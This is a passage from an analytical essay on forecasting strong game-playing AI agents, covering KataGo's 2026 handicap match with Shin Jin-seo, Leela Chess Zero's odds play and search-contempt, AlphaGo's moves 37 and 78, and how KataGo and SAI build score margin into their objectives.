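Before AlphaZero had played any games, there was no rating to extrapolate from. An observer who knew its objective and training method could have forecast that later versions would beat earlier ones and that longer searches would beat shorter ones, but not how quickly it would improve. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after two, but needed 30 hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The objective doesn't imply that AlphaZero would ever overtake Stockfish, because Stockfish also plays to win. Predicting each engine by its goal therefore favors neither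 until there is some evidence about which is better at achieving it.

Evidence about who will win usually comes from past results, and its reliability depends on the range of opponents in those results. Amateurs have repeatedly beaten KataGo with a strategy that ordinary opponents do not use, and people could not have foreseen this from its rating.

### How large a head start?

A handicap makes the forecast harder, because the observer needs to know how much stronger one player is, in the same units as the handicap. *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an essay about playing Stockfish with extra pieces, estimates its author's chance of winning on even terms at one in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 Elo points. The author thinks the true chance is even lower, perhaps about the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. Yet Stockfish could not reliably beat the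 same author when it started without its queen. "Stockfish will find a way to win" is therefore a good forecast for an even game but a bad one with that handicap, and an observer can't tell from Stockfish's objective how large a handicap it can overcome.

In July 2026, KataGo played a handicap match in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player. The Korea Baduk Association organised it for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Shin played Black and began each of the three games with two extra stones on the board. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin chose that handicap because he thought that humans could not win an even game and that three stones would favour him.

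The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo ran on four graphics cards and could reportedly examine about 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds.

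Most experts expected Shin to lose. The Korea Times reported that many would have counted a single win as a success, and that some analysts thought he might need as many as six stones. They had some reason to be pessimistic, since KataGo had dominated professionals at two stones and had often won at three or four, according to 경향신문's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*.

Shin had better information, because he had practised against a program of similar strength. He said in 경향신문's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* that before the organisers approached him, he had never lost with three stones and never won with two. Once he began preparing seriously, he also started to win with two stones, and he set a target of two wins or even three.

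In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, Shin put his chances below 10% if a game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70% if he could take it into the endgame. By those figures, he would have needed to reach a quiet endgame in nearly three out of four games to have an even chance overall. 朝鮮日報 reported only that he gave himself about a 10% chance, which may be his figure for a fight.

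Shin lost the first game and won the next two. The broadcasters' software estimated that he started each game 18.5 points ahead, so the final margins show how much of that lead he gave up.

| Game | Result | Moves | Points Shin lost from his starting lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won; Shin resigned when 28.8 points behind | 245 | about 47 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 |
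| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo's second move approached one of Shin's corner stones from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but told Son that it made a month of preparation useless. Later he tried to split two of KataGo's groups in a fight on the lower side, and the estimated chance of winning favored KataGo for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the corner. Shin resigned with almost two hours left on his clock.

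In the second game, he left KataGo less room by steering the opening into a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board. He followed the sequence without a mistake. He had planned to avoid fighting, but when a fight started in the centre, he cut through a large group of KataGo's stones and came out ahead. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes him as saying he would not have made the cut if he had been short of time. In the third game, he concentrated on territory and was never in serious trouble.

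He did not claim to have settled the matter. Afterwards he said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

### Why the engine gave Shin 99%

International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the broadcast's software gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of a game. Experts thought he would probably lose. Both judgements could be reasonable because they were about different opponents.

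In the first game, Shin's estimated chance of winning was above 99% before it collapsed. In *KataGo new run*, KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, explains that a normal estimate assumes two equal players for the rest of the game. The 99% is thus roughly the chance that a second copy of KataGo would win from Shin's position. It is a poor guide to the chances of a player who will lose a fraction of a point on many of his moves.

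The lead in points is more informative, because it can be compared with the rate at which a particular player loses points. Shin gave up 14 points over about 145 moves in the second game, or about a tenth of a point per move. At that rate, a lead of 18.5 points would last for about 190 of his moves, more than he would make in a normal game. The real danger is one large loss in a fight, as in the first game, which the average doesn't show. This is also why Shin's own forecast depended on whether there would be a fight.

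A 2–1 win for Shin would have had a probability of about 3% if his true chance in each game had been the engine's 99% (3 × 0.99² × 0.01), and also about 3% if it had been 10% (3 × 0.10² × 0.90), so neither figure is a good forecast of this match. Three games are too few to establish his true chance, though the result is consistent with a chance near the upper half of his own conditional forecast.

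### Playing from behind

After the match, Shin told The Korea Times that KataGo's weakness was being too perfect: "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." A losing human player will often try an unsound move, hoping the opponent will make a mistake.

The search would explain this, because it predicts the opponent's replies by working out what the program itself would play. Suppose KataGo is far behind and can play either a solid move or a trap. The solid move would win 2% of the time against a copy of KataGo and 4% against Shin. The trap would win 1% of the time against a copy and 20% against Shin. The search compares only the figures for a copy, so KataGo plays the solid move. It is still trying to win, but with a mistaken belief about its opponent.

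KataGo's developer, lightvector, had tried to correct that belief. In some training games, one side searches much more than the other but starts at a disadvantage, and an extra input indicates which side the network is playing. lightvector reported that the stronger side learned to complicate the game and the weaker side to keep it simple. In high-handicap games, the program stopped opening with invasions of all four corners, perhaps because those invasions settle too much of the board too early. In another post, in *KataGo*, lightvector confirmed that the program plays more aggressively when it gives handicap stones.

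Shin's remark needs some qualification. KataGo pressed him hard in the second game, and he said afterwards that he had briefly thought he might lose. The odd second move in the first game, which lost a point and ruined his plans, is at least the sort of move that this training might encourage. However, the weaker side in the training games never plays badly on purpose, and even with little search it is as strong as a very good amateur. KataGo therefore learns what troubles a copy of itself that searches little, and a professional with five hours on the clock may find quite different things difficult.

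### Chess engines that start a piece down

Chess programmers have gone further in adapting an engine to its opponents. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, and its developers have built versions that give odds by starting the game without a knight, a rook or even the queen.

The first attempt, in March 2024, used an ordinary strong Leela network with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. The grandmaster David Navara beat it at knight odds with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December 2024, a version with a network trained specially for odds games played Awonder Liang, who was rated almost the same as Navara. Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven. Leela's share of the points rose from 30% to 68%, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Liang's match had more fast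 games, which helped Leela, but other leading grandmasters then got similar results.

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping up tension, and that the side giving odds must often accept an even worse position to get winning chances. An ordinary engine is bad at this for the same reason KataGo avoids gambles: it chooses moves as if the opponent will find every good reply. Against such an opponent, a position without a queen is lost whatever the engine plays, so a sound move and a tricky one get almost equally bad scores.

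This is a clear exception to the fifth prediction. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, gave Leela different search budgets at queen odds and measured how often it beat a fixed opponent. With the ordinary search, the win rate rose as the budget increased from 100 to 800 positions per move, then fell as the budget increased further. The developers had been limiting the search to about 800 positions at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds to stop Leela from playing worse.

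| Positions searched per move | Wins with the ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

A small search misses the refutations of some tricks, so it still assigns those tricks some value. A larger search finds the refutations and rejects the tricks, although the real opponent might have fallen for them.

Search-contempt, Joshi's remedy, changes only how the search picks the opponent's replies. At each position where the opponent is to move, the search works normally until it has made a set number of visits. After that, it picks each reply with a probability equal to its share of those visits. If the limit is five visits, and three went to the correct reply and two to a natural mistake, the search will keep following the mistake 40% of the time, however bad it turns out to be. The search still goes on improving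 Leela's own moves. The imagined opponent stays fallible as the search grows, so extra search becomes useful again. Joshi reports that the change gained about 150 rating points against people online.

Leela's objective, both before and after the change, was to maximise its expected result. To forecast its play from that objective, an observer also had to know what assumption about the opponent was built into the search, much as the airport passenger's forecast depends on the friend knowing the roads. That assumption, like the objective, is in the code before the game, so an observer can't invent one afterwards to excuse a loss.

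With these changes, the odds versions of Leela are now better than almost anyone expected. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 games to 2. He then lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura had expected the bigger handicap to make more difference and was surprised to lose. By December 2025, Leela had won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly in blitz at rook odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

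In early 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent without a knight. Several grandmasters failed, but Jeffery Xiong, rated above 2700 at blitz, eventually succeeded, with a total score of 20–14. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela played for closed positions where the opponent could hardly make progress without giving material back, and that beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

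Those results depend heavily on how much time the players have. In the same challenge, the bot performed more than 100 points better when players had at most three minutes for the whole game than when they also got an extra second per move, although practice may explain some of the difference. In Jerusalem, 17 players with an average rating of 2166 played Leela at rook odds. They had 90 minutes each, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. From these scores, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the bot's rating is about 600 points lower in long games than in blitz. No player won with a move accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

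Leela also loses points against weaker players because its settings are chosen for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes badly, it will often allow a draw by repetition, even against someone it would probably have beaten. Its performance rating is higher against stronger players because they play on, while weaker players accept the draw.

The Leela project now estimates that in long games, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when giving rook odds, and with one rated about 2600 when giving knight odds. The experts in Seoul had no such estimates for a two-stone handicap against Shin. The Leela project had over a million odds games to draw on, although most were much faster than the games it was forecasting.

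## Were the unexpected moves good ones?

The second prediction is that a strong agent's surprising moves tend to be good, so an observer who sees an unexpected move should think the agent more likely to succeed. Arbital's argument for this contrasts Deep Blue with the random player RandomBlue, and it depends on the program's ratings being mostly right. In AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the program's ratings were right about one famous surprise and badly wrong about others.

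AlphaGo and Lee played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Five months earlier, AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, but Lee had won 18 world titles and was a much stronger player. In *8 years later*, Lee recalls expecting an easy victory. AlphaGo won every game except the fourth.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to limit its territory. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, which lets the opponent take much of the territory along the side. According to Google Arts & Culture, one commentator checked his screens in case there had been a mistake. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* reports that people at first took the move for an error, and that Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply. Lee later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating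 probabilities, but this move convinced him that the program was creative.

The commentators' first reaction was reasonable. They had seen AlphaGo win one game against a top player, and anyone who still doubted that it was the stronger side had good reason to suspect a blunder, while someone already sure of its strength should have suspected their own judgement. Under the prediction, an observer should raise the forecast only if there is other evidence that the agent is strong.

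The move is famous in large part because Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui has said that this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations, so it is almost certainly an output of the policy network, which had learned to predict human moves from about 160,000 games between strong amateurs. If so, it estimates how often such players would choose the move in that position, not how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to play it.

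A position can also have many moves with that probability, so people play such moves more often than once in 10,000 moves. If 200 of the legal moves in a Go position have a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, people will play one of them about once in every 50 moves, or about twice per player in a 200-move game. Most of those will be mistakes. Estimates for rare moves can also be badly wrong. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), a blog post, describes a chess model that gives every legal move a probability. An expanded version of the model fitted much more sharply than the original but gave near-zero probability to some moves that people had actually played.

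AlphaGo could still choose the move because a low prior delays a move without ruling it out. In the earlier example, the favourite has a value of 0.50 and the unlikely move has a prior of 0.01. If that prior is lowered to 0.0001 and the search values unvisited moves at 0.50, it first tries the move after about 6,000 simulations. If every visit then returns 0.55, the move overtakes the favourite after about 12,000. If the search instead values unvisited moves at 0, the first visit takes about 11 million simulations. Whether AlphaGo finds such a move can therefore depend on this minor setting.

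Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the move must have had a very high value to overcome its prior, but in the example above, a lead of five percentage points is enough once the search has run long enough. Bailey's explanation of where the value came from is more convincing. It probably came from the value network, which learned from self-play, because the rollout policy had learned from human games. Bailey also concludes that the move was not inevitable, since a second AlphaGo trained in the same way might never have explored such moves, and even the same program might have played elsewhere on another day because its rollouts involve random choices. A forecast that AlphaGo would win did not depend on it finding this move.

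Later analysis supports the move. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere and then played where AlphaGo did. The move's effect on the result is less clear. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has called it the critical move of the game. An Younggil, a professional who reviewed the game, thought that Lee's reply was excellent and that control changed hands several times before the endgame. Lee said he never felt ahead.

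A strong surprising move should raise the forecast of a person who had underrated the position by overlooking that move. No move would raise a perfect judge's forecast for the player who makes it, because the best move preserves the position's value and any worse move lowers it. The prediction therefore doesn't require the move to have decided the game.

### Move 78 and the moves after it

Lee had already lost the match before the fourth game. Commentators had begun to think his position in that game was hopeless when he played move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70% when it answered badly. 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* quotes messages Hassabis posted during the game, in which he placed the mistake at move 79 and said that AlphaGo did not detect it until about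 move 87. AlphaGo's estimate then fell sharply, and it played a run of very poor moves between moves 87 and 101. It resigned after move 180.

Google gives Lee's move the same probability as AlphaGo's, 1 in 10,000. The professional Gu Li called it a divine move, but it doesn't seem to have worked against the best defence. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum thread that apetresc (2016) started the same day, another member replied that two professional commentators could not make the move work if Black answered correctly. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. AlphaGo's developers reportedly fixed the problem within months. In *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, wineandgolover passes on a report of a June 2016 talk in which Aja Huang of DeepMind said that the program now found the right reply.

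Very strong players made moves 37 and 78, and after each move a spectator should have expected the player who made it to do better. AlphaGo's moves from 87 onwards were also surprising, but a spectator who took them as signs of hidden strength would have been wrong many times in a row.

The difference is partly due to where the unlikely move came in the search. Move 37 was one of AlphaGo's own options, at the root of the tree. Before Lee played move 78, it was an unlikely reply deeper in the tree, where the search is much slower to try such moves. That helps to explain why AlphaGo left itself open to move 78, but not why it answered wrongly after Lee played it. David Ormerod, who reviewed the games, suspected that the search had neglected an important line because it looked unpromising. More search does not always fix this. When an amateur later gave the position to Leela Zero, another Go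 program, its first replies matched AlphaGo's even after a million simulations.

The poor moves after move 87 probably have another cause. Ormerod considered them typical of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. When every sensible move is losing, the program's estimates for all of them are very low, and small errors can decide which move ranks first. A pointless threat may rank first because AlphaGo's crude rollouts sometimes leave out the obvious answer to it. A strong human opponent will find that answer, and the threat usually leaves the program worse off.

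For most of the match, AlphaGo's surprising moves seem to have been strong moves more often than blunders, but that stopped being true once it was losing. People familiar with older Go programs recognised the type of error it then made, which counts against predicting its moves from its goal in losing positions. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning fell sharply just as its surprising moves became unreliable, so anyone who could see the estimate would have had a warning.

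By the fifth game, the audience was less sure how to judge AlphaGo's odd moves. Michael Redmond, the American commentator, thought move 48 looked like a mistake, similar to the one in game 4. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, wrote that an early move looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won a close game after 280 moves, but the win doesn't show which description was right, because a strong player can win after a bad move.

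### What gets called brilliant

Famous moves are poor evidence for the prediction that unexpected moves will be good, because people pick them as examples after learning how they turned out. Hassabis has pointed out that anyone can play an original move in Go by playing at random, and that a move counts as creative only if it is also effective. By that definition a creative move cannot be a bad one, and people call surprising moves that fail something else, such as "bugs".

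Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, studied how people apply such labels. They took 8,574 games from the most popular user-annotated collections on the chess site Lichess, in which users had marked 820 moves as brilliant. For each annotated move, they searched the preceding position with a strong Leela Chess Zero network and with a version of Maia, a network trained to imitate human players, rated about 1900. They ran five searches with each network, ranging from 10 to 100,000 positions, and trained a classifier on the shapes of the resulting trees and the estimated chances of winning.

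The classifier separated brilliant moves from others with 79% accuracy on balanced classes, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was only 61% when based on the strong network's estimates, from the largest search, of the chance of winning before and after the move. So people were not simply marking the strongest moves as brilliant. After a search of 10 positions, both networks tended to give brilliant moves low estimates. As the search grew, Leela's estimates for them rose above those for the other moves, while Maia's stayed much lower than Leela's.

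Zaidi and Guerzhoy then changed one input, replacing Maia's estimate after the move with the lowest possible value and leaving the strong network's estimate unchanged. The classifier's score for brilliance, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.026 on average. The increase was statistically clear but small, perhaps because the classifier still had the rest of Maia's search tree. The result fits a description of a brilliant move as a good move that a modest player would not recognize as good.

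The comparison can't show that surprising moves tend to be good, because its data left out the moves that annotators had marked as bad. Brilliant moves show what a good surprise looks like, but measuring how often surprising moves are good requires data that includes the bad ones.

### Does breaking with precedent cost anything?

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They included the first 60 moves of each game, whether or not anyone admired them. KataGo chose its own best move in every position, and they scored the human move by how much lower its estimated chance of winning was than that of KataGo's move. They called a move novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the database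 contained.

The table shows how much better or worse moves were, on average, than familiar moves played before superhuman Go programs appeared in 2016–2017. The figures are in percentage points of winning chance and account for differences between players and between stages of the game.

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

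For 66 years, professionals who left the known sequences took a slight loss of about 0.6 points. Afterwards the loss was about 0.1 points, and professionals also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

Copying doesn't account for all of this. Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game has left known sequences and players can hardly be playing from memory. Adding 600,000 program moves to the historical record, so that copies of them would not count as novel, barely changed the trend in novelty.

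These are human moves, so they test the prediction about AlphaGo only indirectly. They do suggest that the tradition AlphaGo ignored had excluded many sound moves. For the professionals, novelty was a weak sign of a worse move before 2016 and almost no sign of move quality afterwards. It was never a sign of a better move. Being the first to play a sequence also doesn't necessarily mean playing a move that observers think unlikely. More than half of the novel moves came before move 10, and many of them may not have surprised anyone.

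Using KataGo as the judge may also exaggerate the improvement. Professionals now study with programs like it, so part of the improvement could come from learning to play moves that KataGo rates highly, including any it rates wrongly. The size and timing of the change make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but only results against opponents with other habits could show how much it contributes.

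### How often can people guess the move?

A stronger player's moves can be partly predictable. About 40% of the professional moves in the Go study matched KataGo's choice, in positions with hundreds of legal moves. The professionals were choosing their own moves, and might have matched KataGo more often if they had been trying to guess its choice.

AlphaZero's chess openings are another example. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero, which had seen no human games, discovered the 12 most popular human openings, each played more than 100,000 times in an online database, and played them all frequently in training. Someone who expected AlphaZero to open much as strong humans do would often have been right. The overlap is large, although the training games included some deliberate variety, so AlphaZero did not necessarily rate all 12 equally highly.

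None of this contradicts the prediction, which concerns only the moves that surprise people. Two players aiming for the same result in the same game should often find the same good moves. But surprising moves are a minority, and stories about move 37 give a misleading idea of how such programs usually play.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for that minority. They collected chess positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line that AlphaZero's search favoured with lines that it had rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's internal activations that told them apart:

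minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the lines

Here z⁺ denotes the activations along the favoured line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's components, keeps the direction simple. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Each direction found this way was a candidate concept, something that AlphaZero's plans consistently increase or avoid.

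Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed two further tests. In the first, Schut and colleagues trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating each concept and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second test eliminated 27.1% of the remainder, because patterns in human games could account for those concepts just as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games could.

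Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to find AlphaZero's move in positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied its calculations for the same positions and then tried new ones.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The number of puzzles implies that each player faced 12 or 16 at each stage. The percentages then correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was one puzzle. The study had no comparison group, so easier puzzles or practice could explain part of the improvement. The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero rather than the quality of the moves, because an answer counted as correct only if AlphaZero had chosen it.

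The grandmasters' comments are some separate evidence that the moves were good. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where a pawn could chase it away, and planned to retreat it to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. The detour provokes Black into advancing the pawn to h6, which weakens the king's position enough for a later queen sacrifice by White to work in one line. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice loses. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster agreed that provoking the pawn was clever.

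In another position, AlphaZero played to advance a pawn in front of its own king, breaking a rule that every student learns. The grandmaster called the idea unnatural but could explain what it achieved. Some concepts were harder to learn. One player found AlphaZero's move in a position where it favored space over material, but missed a similar idea in a later test.

Strong players could follow and partly learn the reasons for these moves, as the prediction suggests they would. If AlphaZero had been playing odd moves at random and winning because of its other moves, the grandmasters would have had little to learn from the odd ones. The study is weaker evidence of how often AlphaZero's surprising moves are sound, because Schut and colleagues selected positions where its play was both unusual and teachable. It also shows that surprise depends on the observer, since a move that only a quarter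 of world-class players would find one week can be found by nearly half of them the next.

### A fair test

None of the three studies asked people for a forecast before each move and then checked what happened when the agent surprised them. A test of that kind could use a fixed set of games, chosen before anyone had played them, and could run as follows:

1. Before each of the agent's moves, an observer gives a probability to every legal move and to each possible result of the game.
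2. The agent moves, and the observer revises the forecast of the result before seeing the opponent's reply.
3. Every move to which the observer gave less than, say, a 1% chance goes into the surprising group, including moves that nobody would remember afterwards.
4. When the games are over, the researchers compare the results with the forecasts from before and after the surprising moves.

Suppose there are 400 surprising moves, one from each of 400 games without draws. On average, observers give the agent a 60% chance of winning before the move and 68% after it. If the agent wins about 68% of the games, the observers were right to raise their forecasts. If it wins about 60%, they should have left their forecasts unchanged, and if it wins fewer, they should have lowered them. Chance would typically move the result by about 2.4 percentage points, so 400 games are enough to distinguish 68% from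 60%.

The comparison needs a control, because observers who underrate the agent would see it beat their forecasts even after ordinary moves. The agent should beat the earlier forecasts by more after surprising moves than after unsurprising ones. A second check would be to play some games by drawing moves at random from the observers' own probabilities, as RandomBlue does. In those games, surprising moves should lead to worse results than forecast.

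The observers' probabilities also need checking. If moves they rate at 1% turn up 5% of the time, many of the supposed surprises reflect poor forecasts. A threshold of 1% is practical because checking it takes far fewer positions than checking a claim of 1 in 10,000.

Whether an agent's unexpected moves are good depends on how strong the observer is. Move 37 surprised professionals, but KataGo would not have rated it very unlikely. If the observer is much stronger than the agent, the agent's unexpected moves should mostly be bad, because a move that a stronger player thinks unlikely is usually a mistake. Researchers should therefore use amateurs and professionals as separate groups of observers, and state in advance for which group they expect the agent's surprising moves to be good.

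A game's final result is a noisy measure of any single move, so exact evaluations would help, even if only for some positions. *Analyzing KataGo*, a thesis on Go endgames, used a solver that plays certain endgames perfectly. KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against the solver, which leaves enough failures to study. In endgames the solver can handle, researchers could check whether each surprising move kept the best achievable result, without relying on another engine that might make the same errors as KataGo.

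It would also be worth recording the program's own estimate of its winning chances at each move and hiding it from observers while they forecast. DeepMind still had these estimates for the Lee match. Its commentary on the games, *Challenge Match*, gives AlphaGo's estimate after move 26 of game 5 as 56%. Researchers could then check whether surprising moves are usually sound in comfortable positions and usually bad after the estimate suddenly collapses, as the match with Lee suggests.

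Observers should also be allowed to name, in advance, types of position in which they distrust the program. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, about KataGo's training, lists blind spots for unusual shapes among the weaknesses of modern Go programs. If KataGo's surprising moves in such positions were mostly bad, the prediction would fail there, even if its surprising moves elsewhere were good on average.

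## What do these agents do with anything their objective leaves out?

A search that compares moves by a written objective gives no weight to anything the objective omits. The third and fourth predictions follow from this. If the objective omits something people like, such as a big win, the agent should give it up for even a slightly better chance of winning. The agent should also find exploits when the objective leaves out something people take for granted, such as playing a game the way its designers intended.

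### Winning by half a point

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Ke moved first, so AlphaGo started with 7.5 points of compensation, known as komi. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win, and takes the path it rates as most certain. The games against Lee Sedol all ended in resignation, so they had no final margins. But Irpan (2016), blogging during that match, wrote that commentators on the second game found it strange that AlphaGo played seemingly bad moves that gave up points.

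Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and has two plans. The safe plan has a 99% chance of winning by one point, and the ambitious plan has a 98% chance of winning by twenty. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both plans lose by the same margin when they fail.

| | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% | 98% |
| Expected result (win = 1, loss = −1) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Expected margin in points | 0.98 | 19.2 |

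AlphaGo compares only the chances of winning, so it takes the safe plan and gives up 19 points for one percentage point.

Strong human players also simplify the game when they are ahead, so this behaviour alone hardly distinguishes AlphaGo from a good imitation of a professional. Giving up points for no extra safety is more telling. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) point to endgame moves of this kind in AlphaGo's published games and trace them to its win-or-lose reward. When every reasonable move wins, its estimates of the chance of winning are all close to 100%, so they don't separate a good move from one that throws away two points.

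When several moves win, the objective doesn't determine which one such a program will choose. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, Wu (2019) notes that when all moves have the same value, the search formula divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy network's priors. The choice in a decided position therefore depends largely on habits from training. These habits don't count against the third prediction, because they don't make the program less likely to win.

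Giving up spare points is harmless only if the program's estimates are right. A spare ten points would protect a player against its own mistakes, but a program that ignores the margin gives that protection no weight. Okun, reporting from the event where Ke played, writes that DeepMind's David Silver described the newest AlphaGo as three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee. Silver warned that the figure might not carry over to handicaps against humans. Professionals suggested this was because a version of AlphaGo that receives three stones starts far ahead, plays slowly, and gives its stronger opponent plenty of chances to catch up.

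### Putting the margin into the objective

Morandin and colleagues expect that training a Go program to maximise its final score, the obvious way to make it play for points, would be unstable, because a single point can change the winner. The program would also risk losing games it could have won for the chance of a larger margin. A plan that wins by 100 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by one has an expected margin of 29.3 points, so the program would choose it over a certain 20-point win.

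KataGo's designer, David Wu, kept winning as the main part of the objective and added a smaller term for the score. If x is the final margin, KataGo's search maximises the expected value of

u(x) = ±1 + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, b is the width of the board and x₀ is the margin the network expects when the search begins. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 afterwards.

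In the example above, suppose that KataGo expects to win by ten points, so x₀ is 10, and that c is 0.4. The safe plan then has a utility of about 0.87 and the ambitious plan about 1.08. KataGo would choose the ambitious plan as long as that plan's chance of winning stayed above about 89%.

The arctangent flattens out far from the expected margin, which keeps the program from pursuing huge wins. The first twenty points above x₀ add about 0.21 to the utility, and the next twenty add only 0.08. The score term can vary by at most 0.8, while the difference between winning and losing is 2, so a certain win always has higher utility than a certain loss. Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps.

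If a program whose objective was only to win regularly accepted a lower chance of winning for a bigger margin, that would count against the third prediction. KataGo's objective includes the margin, so it implies this trade. But someone who summarised that objective as "KataGo plays to win" would get these choices wrong, sometimes badly, so the forecast has to start from the objective's actual formula.

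KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. Without these predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. But a program could predict the score perfectly and still give points away if its search ranked moves only by the chance of winning.

Morandin and colleagues found a way to make a program fight for points while it still maximises a chance of winning. Their program, SAI, estimates what that chance would be if the player received x bonus points:

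chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead, including komi, and β is higher when the lead is more certain. Suppose β is 1 and the player leads by ten points. A move that keeps the whole lead has a 99.995% chance of winning, and a move that wastes three points has a 99.91% chance. The network's errors can easily hide that difference. If the program calculates the chances as if it had to give the opponent ten points, they become 50% and about 5%, and the wasteful move is obviously worse.

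Morandin and colleagues produced a family of agents by adjusting the imaginary penalty. The greediest agent treats every position as balanced and tries to take every point. On a 9×9 board, SAI beat a professional. It also beat a player of professional strength after giving away six extra points.

A chess program that maximises only the result doesn't favour a checkmate in five moves over one in fifty, because both count as one win. Leela Chess Zero sometimes moved its pieces back and forth in winning positions, which its developers called "shuffling". *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (Leela Chess Zero, 2020) announced a "moves left head", an extra output of the network that predicts how much longer the game will last. Haque (2021) lists it among the features that the original AlphaZero did not have.

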